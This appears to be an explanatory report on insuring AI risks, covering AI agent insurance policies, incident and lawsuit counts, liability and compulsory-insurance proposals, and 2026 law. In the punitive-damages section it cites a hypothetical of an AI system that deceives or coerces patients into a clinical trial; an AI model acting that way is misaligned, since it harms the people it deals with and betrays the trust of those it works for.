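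The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links its cover to the AIUC-1 standard. According to Fortune (2025), it offers the standard, the audits and the insurance, which it prices according to how safe the agent is. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists a coverage limit of $50 million. To stay certified, a company must undergo quarterly red teaming and an annual review of its legal, technical and operating practices, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*.

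The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It doesn't report how many tests its agents failed. The tests averaged about 417 per category, so even if the agents failed none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate in each category. The tests were also deliberate attacks modelled on known failures, so they are weak evidence of how often the agents fail in ordinary use. A deployer should check that any certificate covers its own tools and permissions, since ElevenLabs describes agents built on its platform as "up to 75% of the way" to certification.

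Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It says unexpected errors in a model's everyday performance trigger the cover, which it considers suited to frequent, small losses. The insurer Mosaic has offered a version to AI developers and vendors since February 2026, as Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. This version pays up to €15 million if a model misses an accuracy target that the vendor guaranteed to its customer, and Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each risk, according to The Royal Gazette. Munich Re's *aiSelf* is for businesses that use AI in their own operations.

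Suppose the payments company bought performance cover that paid $400 for each wrongful payment beyond 100 a year. In a year with 200 wrongful payments, the company would receive $40,000. A $75,000 fraud would count as one more wrongful payment and add at most $400. This type of policy would protect the company if the agent turned out much less accurate than expected, but it would cover almost none of a rare, large loss.

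| Policy | What makes it pay | Highest announced limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident", including some losses of the customer's own money | None given | Small or medium-sized US business, from January 2027 |
| Armilla | A claim or investigation after an AI failure | $25 million | Certification of the AI system |
| AIUC | Harm caused by an AI agent | $50 million | AIUC-1 certification |
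| Munich Re, through Mosaic | A model missing its agreed target | €15 million | AI developers and vendors only |

HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Testudo began underwriting AI liability for mid-sized companies in January, with a limit that AgentInsured puts at $9.25 million. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording in 2024 that covers fraudulent transfer instructions, including those that use deepfakes. A company with a Coalition policy should check whether that wording applies when the instruction deceives an AI agent rather than a person.

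Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies on behalf of insurers that bear most or all of the losses. A buyer should therefore find out which insurer backs the policy and how long it has agreed to do so.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found 461 combinations of a threat and an insurance product where the insurer had taken a visible position. The product expressly covered the threat in 53% of them and excluded it in 20%, and the position was unclear in 28%. These percentages make cover look more common than it is. More than half of the 26 products are specialist AI policies, and each counts as much as a standard cyber policy that thousands of businesses hold. The figures also come largely from marketing material, and the paper calls them an upper bound. None of the products covers an insurer's accumulated losses when one model fails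 for many customers.

The announcements by Armilla, ElevenLabs and Cowbell give no premiums and no record of claims paid, so a buyer can't tell whether a quote is competitive or how an insurer behaves after a loss. The payments company has a rough price benchmark, because under the earlier pricing rule a fraud policy with a $150,000 limit would cost about $25,000 a year. For a company of its size, a $25 million limit matters much less than the retention and any sublimit on theft of its own funds.

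### Incidents, lawsuits and the missing claims record

The RAND study also contains some of the first data on AI losses. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and 249 generative AI lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation. They found that 599 of the incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. Only some of the remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits concern businesses whose AI system made a mistake.

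Other counts are very different. US lawsuits over generative AI passed 700 between 2020 and 2025, and filings rose by 978%, according to data from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* counts 189 US cases and enforcement actions involving AI since 2012. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an MIT count, collected by the insurer Allianz, in which AI incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025.

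| Count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Generative AI lawsuits in one database | 249 |
| Gallagher Re | US generative AI lawsuits, 2020 to 2025 | More than 700 |
| Armilla | US AI cases and enforcement actions since 2012 | 189 |
| Trout and colleagues | AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone | About 800 |

Armilla's count covers the longest period and has the lowest total, so the differences must come mostly from what each organisation includes. An insurer could get a frequency four times higher just by choosing another list.

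Even if these lists agreed, none could replace a claims record, which shows how many policies were in force and what the insurer paid. A lawsuit is only an allegation, which a court may dismiss, and a single class action can represent thousands of losses. Journalists favour unusual stories over expensive ones. Air Canada's chatbot error became famous although it cost only C$812. That is less than most businesses' retentions, so an insurer would probably never have recorded it.

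Insurers' own files are not much better so far. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but AI doesn't appear among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says this is partly because most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in a claim. It is following AI-related claims worth millions of euros and believes that confirmed losses are "just the tip of the iceberg". But Allianz sells insurance against these risks, and there would also be few labelled claims if there were few losses. In one case in its files, an outage hit a large retailer's supply platform, and warehouses that relied on AI for forecasting and stock control had to use paper, which led to wrong deliveries and delays. AI hadn't caused the outage, but Allianz concluded that dependence on AI cost more than the outage itself.

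Businesses that deploy AI "barely register" in the RAND data, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). This is some evidence that deployers have not yet faced many large public lawsuits, since journalists and lawyers would probably have noticed them. It is hardly any evidence about ordinary mistakes, because a company that pays the wrong supplier has nobody to sue except perhaps its vendor, and no reason to tell a journalist. If 10,000 companies each ran a payments agent as accurate as the clerks, the agents would make 400,000 wrongful payments a year and cost their owners $160 million, and possibly none of those payments would appear in either database.

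Better records will depend on how insurers code their claims. Allianz is building a system that would classify AI claims by the cause of the loss, across all its kinds of insurance. It separates losses that an AI system causes directly from those that involve criminals using AI, outages made worse by dependence on AI, or disputes about how a company governs or describes its AI. Only the first group would help an insurer of payment agents estimate how often the agents make mistakes, and the insurer would still need to know how many payments they had made.

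## Proposals for liability rules, compulsory insurance and public backstops

The payments company already has good reason to prevent fraud, because it would lose its own money. It has less reason to protect other people. The agent can read suppliers' bank details, and if it leaked them, the suppliers would bear most of the losses. How much the company spends on preventing a leak depends on whether the law would make it pay and whether it could afford to.

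Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost suppliers $50 million, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth having because it would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year. But if the suppliers can't sue, the company gains nothing by buying it. If they can sue and the company has only $5 million in assets, bankruptcy caps its loss at $5 million, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $25,000 a year. In both cases the company is financially better off without the safeguard.

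Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause "judgment-proof". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once damages would bankrupt a firm, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Large AI developers can be in this position too. Allen reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

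The best evidence that requiring firms to show they can pay for harm changes their behaviour comes from the oil and gas industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites economist Judson Boomhower's study of producers in Texas. After the state required producers to post a bond against clean-up costs, many of the smallest left the industry and environmental damage fell.

Liability also matters more when the victims are not the developer's customers. Customers who think an agent is risky can pay less for it or choose another, which gives the developer a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. The suppliers in the example can't apply that pressure, because they never chose the agent and may not know it exists.

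### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents in the US, a victim has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. In practice, courts often compare the defendant with the rest of its industry. If no other company uses the $100,000 safeguard, the payments company could leave it out and owe the suppliers nothing. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions that are not yet standard.

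Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would treat the development of frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which courts already consider abnormally dangerous. State legislatures could also order courts to apply strict liability to certain AI harms, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, and lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars. This exception answers the common objection that strict liability could slow the adoption of safer technologies. A robotaxi firm that halved road deaths would still have to pay for every remaining death its cars caused, while human drivers pay only when they are at fault.

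Strict liability still fails if the harm is too large for anyone to pay. Weil's answer is to charge for the large risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The injuries are limited, but the system has revealed a willingness to deceive people that could have been catastrophic elsewhere. Each patient would receive punitive damages of:

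*S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)*

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. *C_P* is the patient's compensation, and *C_T* is the total expected compensation for everyone the system harms. *E_P* measures how closely the risk of uncompensable harm is tied to the patient's kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

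In Weil's example, the system carries a one in a million chance of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, *N* is $80 billion. A patient who suffered $1 million of the $100 million in total injuries would then receive $800 million in punitive damages, assuming the two *E* terms are equal. Unless the developer prevented every injury, it could reduce the $80 billion it owes only by lowering the risk of extinction, not by injuring fewer patients.

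These figures also show the scheme's main difficulties. Few companies could pay $80 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns at a smaller scale. The punitive award is also 800 times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. *N* also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a system could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to cause them, which would give a lower bound. Two competent experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the damages would differ by the same factor.

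Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the signal to developers would be so noisy that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first. LawAI acknowledges that some uninsurable risks may not be preceded by such accidents, and that it is hard to hold a leading laboratory liable for provoking its rivals into a less careful race.

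### Requiring cover without a loss record

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for a possible disaster in advance, through a yearly premium. If the payments company had to carry $50 million of cover for leaks, the premium would have to include at least $500,000 for expected losses. Buying the safeguard would cut the premium by $250,000, enough to cover the safeguard's cost, if the insurer noticed it and adjusted the price. A legislature requiring such cover has to choose an amount before anyone has a loss record, as American lawmakers have done for rockets and nuclear reactors.

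**Space launches.** Before a private company can launch a rocket from the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a "maximum probable loss" by estimating where debris could fall and how many people and how much property it could hit. For harm to the public, the maximum probable loss is the largest loss with a probability of at least one in 10 million. For damage to government property, the threshold is one in 100,000. Suppose the FAA estimates a one in 100,000 chance of public losses above $10 million, a one in 10 million chance of losses above $80 million, and a one in a billion chance of losses above $900 million. The company would have to show that it could cover $80 million, usually by buying insurance.

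The law caps the requirement at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property, or at the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable price, if that is less. The government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress approves the money. Congress adopted this arrangement in 1988 for a limited period and has repeatedly extended it.

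No launch record could confirm a probability of one in 10 million, and the chance of an error in the model is surely higher than that. But the rule gives every applicant the same method and a definite answer, and the layers above the insurance absorb some of the error. The rule would suit an AI agent with firm limits. Suppose a firm's agent pays bills for 40 clients, and each client's bank allows at most $75,000 to leave before staff would notice a fraud. Even if one forgery worked on every account, the clients would lose $3 million, so a regulator could require $3 million of cover without knowing the failure rate. A general-purpose model used by millions of people has no such limit, and a calculation of its maximum probable loss would be mostly expert guesses.

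**Nuclear reactors.** The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set its requirement by what insurers were willing to sell, which was $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with payments from the industry itself, and the current arrangement for large commercial reactors has these layers:

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | The plant's insurer |
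| Industry assessment | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for claims and legal costs | The owners of every large reactor in the country |
| Anything above that | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

The two funded layers add up to about $16 billion. Owners pay the assessment only after an accident, in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

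*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how nuclear liability law makes claims simpler for victims. They don't have to prove fault, and all claims go through the reactor's operator, even if a supplier made the faulty part. US law removes the need to prove fault less directly than many other countries do. Operators give up their usual legal defences only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it declined to do for Three Mile Island.

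The amounts have never been closely related to the size of the worst accident. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times what the American layers would provide. Trout also criticises the fees that the government charged for its own promise. They depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running a reactor more safely.

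Trout proposes making developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Insurance against these events would be compulsory. Weil favours insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

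*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns against a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits, which would mostly cover routine losses. It favors requiring only a few large developers to carry insurance, and only against catastrophes. It also proposes banning pure captives (insurers owned by the company they insure), because a developer insured this way would still have only its own money at stake.

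Requiring developers to buy insurance that no insurer will sell amounts to a ban. Nuclear insurers needed heavy government pressure before they offered any cover. The space launch rules avoid a ban by never requiring more cover than the market sells at a reasonable price. Compulsory insurance can also shut out small developers. That may be the right result if they could not pay for the harm they risk, but it would entrench the largest developers.

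### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government insurance

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues suggest one for frontier developers, as a layer of cover between ordinary insurance and government. Members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to inspect the others, and they have the technical knowledge to do it. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes separate mutuals for different industries that use agents, modelled on the protection and indemnity clubs that shipowners have run since 1855.

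The small number of AI developers is an obstacle to a developers' mutual. A $10 billion loss would cost each member roughly $105 million if shared among about 95 reactors, but $2 billion if shared among five AI developers. If the members' models shared a flaw, the members might also need the money at the same time. Competitors who discuss release dates with each other risk breaking antitrust law, so the mutual would probably need the government's permission.

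Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. An insurer might sell $500 million of bonds, with the money held in a separate account. Investors earn high interest, but if a defined disaster happens before the bonds mature, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster could cause technology shares to crash on the same day, so investors would want higher interest. They would also need a definition of the disaster that nobody could dispute, such as a set number of hours of outage at a named provider. Such a definition is harder to write for a subtle fault that corrupts payments over several months.

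According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers could probably absorb a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, but governments would have to provide most of the capacity beyond that. Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and on how likely experts thought various disasters were.

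The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but would want to report low risks. Trout therefore proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than predicted earn a reward equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the average predicted share. If 30% of experts say the risk is above 1% and people predicted 20%, that answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41. When most others answer honestly, answering honestly earns the highest expected score. The government could also leave out a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

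The method rewards experts for giving honest opinions, but those opinions can still be wrong about an unprecedented disaster. If all the experts overlook the same danger, none of them loses money for it. The fee could also have the same weakness as the nuclear fees. If it depends mainly on computing power, a developer can lower it by training a smaller model but not by training a safer one, unless the survey asks about each developer separately.

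Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions to it. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, while a project with a single $4 million contribution would receive only that $4 million. Developers would have an incentive to back each other's projects just to collect the subsidy, so Trout accepts that the programme would need rules against collusion.

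### The four proposals in the CSIS paper

In a September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Allen makes four recommendations that depend less on new liability law. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea behind the fourth, paid for the research.

Under one proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of voluntary, anonymous reports of AI incidents, as NASA does for near misses in aviation. Pilots file tens of thousands of reports a year because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. A new law would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The payments company could report a near miss without telling its suppliers or competitors. As with lists of lawsuits, an insurer would still need to know the total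 number of payments made by agents to calculate an incident rate.

A working group of state insurance regulators would advise on how broad AI exclusions should be, identify what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, gave its insurers a similar order on cyber losses in 2019. Allen objects in particular to W. R. Berkley's exclusion of claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, because a plaintiff could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in a lawsuit. The group would have to act quickly, because Verisk, which drafts standard insurance forms, said in July that it was considering new exclusions for AI agents.

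**A staged federal backstop.** Allen proposes that Congress prepare layers of coverage like those for nuclear power, but wait for loss data before setting the amounts. He cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues that combines about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would pay $9.5 billion of a $30 billion loss. The law would have to define in advance which model failures count and who certifies them.

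Developers and insurers who expect the government to pay for the worst losses have less reason to prevent them. Allen cites evidence that the federal terrorism programme has had this effect, but he overlooks it when he says that the backstop would never pay, and so would cost nothing, if private insurance proves adequate. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends a separate federal programme for cyber losses that would limit the problem. Insurers would keep a set share of losses, the government's total would be capped, and taxpayers would recover the money later.

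The government could start gathering estimates of insurers' losses before it commits any money. Under the terrorism programme, officials describe a hypothetical attack and ask insurers what it would cost them. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. The estimates would show how much insurers could owe for a given disaster, but not how likely it is.

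Under one proposal, governments would license private organisations, called verifiers, to check AI systems against measurable standards, and a system that passed would get some legal benefit. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that a public authority would license the verifiers and that state proposals bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help against crude conflicts of interest, but a verifier could still win business by being lenient. It also has less reason to be strict than an insurer, which pays when its assessment is wrong. Much therefore depends on whether the licensing authority rechecks some of the verifiers' work.

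### Whether insurers reduce harm

Many of these proposals assume that insurers make their customers safer. The evidence for this is mixed, and in several of the best-known successes it is hard to separate the insurers' effect from the effects of other changes.

US car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. Trout and colleagues say its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. That work can't account for most of the fall, since the institute began publishing its crash-test ratings only in 1995. There is better evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in safety. In the institute's own research, drivers hit on the left side were about 70% less likely to die in cars with a good side-impact rating than in cars with a poor one. Careful drivers may prefer well-rated cars, but this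 is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because careful driving matters much less once another vehicle has hit the car.

In the 1980s American anaesthetists began the Closed Claims Project, which studies insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. In 1989 reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries in the files. Monitors that track a patient's oxygen and breathing became standard, deaths fell sharply and insurance became easier to buy. The whole profession adopted the monitors, so selection of careful doctors probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the technology was also getting better and cheaper. The doctors' own society ran the project, and insurers' most important contribution was sharing their files.

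After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to the regulator. Because every operator belongs, the industry's improvement can't be explained by safer operators choosing to join. But government regulation tightened in the same years, and the institute's threats work partly because the regulator can shut a plant. Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from a specialist insurer when the accident happened.

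The evidence from cyber insurance is the most vulnerable to selection bias. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst US cyber insurers widened when ransomware spread, and Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to loss control. But an insurer that turned away companies with weak security would have had the same good results without making anyone safer, because those companies would have suffered their losses uninsured or while insured by a rival.

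Two other studies better separate selection from changes in behaviour. In a study of US drivers who could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, safer drivers were more likely to accept, and they then became 30% safer still. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks, whose owners must be able to pay for leaks. When Michigan closed a public fund that covered tanks regardless of their condition, owners had to turn to private insurers that considered it, and leaks fell by more than 20%. Owners needed cover under both systems, so careful owners choosing to buy insurance can't explain the fall.

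Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 to help a payments company secure its AI agent, which cuts expected losses by $10,000 a year. A year later, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer company a lower premium. If the company switches, the first insurer will have recovered only half of its money. Insurers that work together or face no competitors have less of this problem, which may be why joint research institutes and specialist insurers account for so many of insurers' successes in prevention.

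Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, give a more serious warning based on cyber insurance in a 2025 paper. Liability insurers can save money by preventing harm or by making it harder for victims to win in court. After a data breach, cyber insurers often send the customer to lawyers, who may tell investigators to put little in writing to limit what plaintiffs can obtain. The insurer pays less, but the customer and other companies learn less about how to prevent the next breach. If a forged invoice exposed suppliers' bank details, the payments company's insurer would have the same reason to discourage a frank report.

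In an Econofact article, Wolff adds that cyber insurers have lacked reliable historical data, and that assessing cyber risk can take technical expertise and close access to a customer's systems. She expects AI risk to be even harder to assess because AI is more complex and is changing quickly. She and Schwarcz therefore want regulators to require standardised incident reports. Clearer or stricter liability would also give companies less reason to hide evidence, because a company that has to pay regardless of fault gains little by concealing its carelessness.

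The size and frequency of losses also seem to matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made pollution worse, while insurance against large spills and leaks reduced them. On this evidence, a specialist insurer or mutual covering a few frontier developers has a reasonable chance of reducing catastrophic risk. Ordinary policies for thousands of companies with payment agents look much more like cyber insurance, and there is less reason to expect them to make agents safer.

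### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply security updates. The directive doesn't require them to carry insurance.

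Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A European company in the payments company's position could not use it to recover $75,000 that its agent sent to a forger. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

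US federal law does not require AI developers or the companies that deploy agents to carry insurance for AI losses, but some states require cover for particular uses. California, for example, requires companies that operate self-driving cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

The 2026 state laws and bills that Allen describes rely on audits, reporting and legal protection instead of compulsory insurance:

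- **Illinois and New York** require frontier developers to have outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Connecticut** will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Courts will give their findings a defined weight as evidence.
- **Ohio** has a bill, still in committee in August, that would presume a verified system's owner not liable for the risks the verifier checked. A victim could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or that the owner had misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk.
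- **California** has considered a bill that would protect certified AI systems from some lawsuits.

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed verifier and undergo checks every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which could affect the audit rules in Illinois and New York.

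The Ohio bill would weaken the incentive that strict liability is meant to create, because the owner of a verified system would have little legal reason to add precautions the verifier hadn't asked for. The payments company's suppliers could also find it harder to recover losses after a leak, so they would depend heavily on how well the verifier had tested the agent.
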